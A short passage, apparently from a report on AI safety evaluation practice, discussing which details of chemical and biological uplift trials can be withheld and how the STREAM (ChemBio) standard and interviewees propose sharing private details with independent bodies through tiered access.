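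It is reasonable to keep some details of a trial secret. A full task description or a high-scoring plan could help an attacker, and results for each step could reveal where people most often fail. In a trial with a few well-known specialists, individual scores might identify the participants. But publishing group sizes, the number of graders, the date the cut-off was chosen, or overall scores from a few dozen anonymous novices rarely carries such risks.

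When details must stay private, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. Developers that do this lose no credit under the standard. Interviewees proposed a similar system of tiered access, in which outside experts see more than the public does and an advisory board helps decide what is too dangerous to publish. One interviewee noted that outside researchers can secure the right to publish by contract, but their ability to negotiate this depends partly on how much they rely on the developer.
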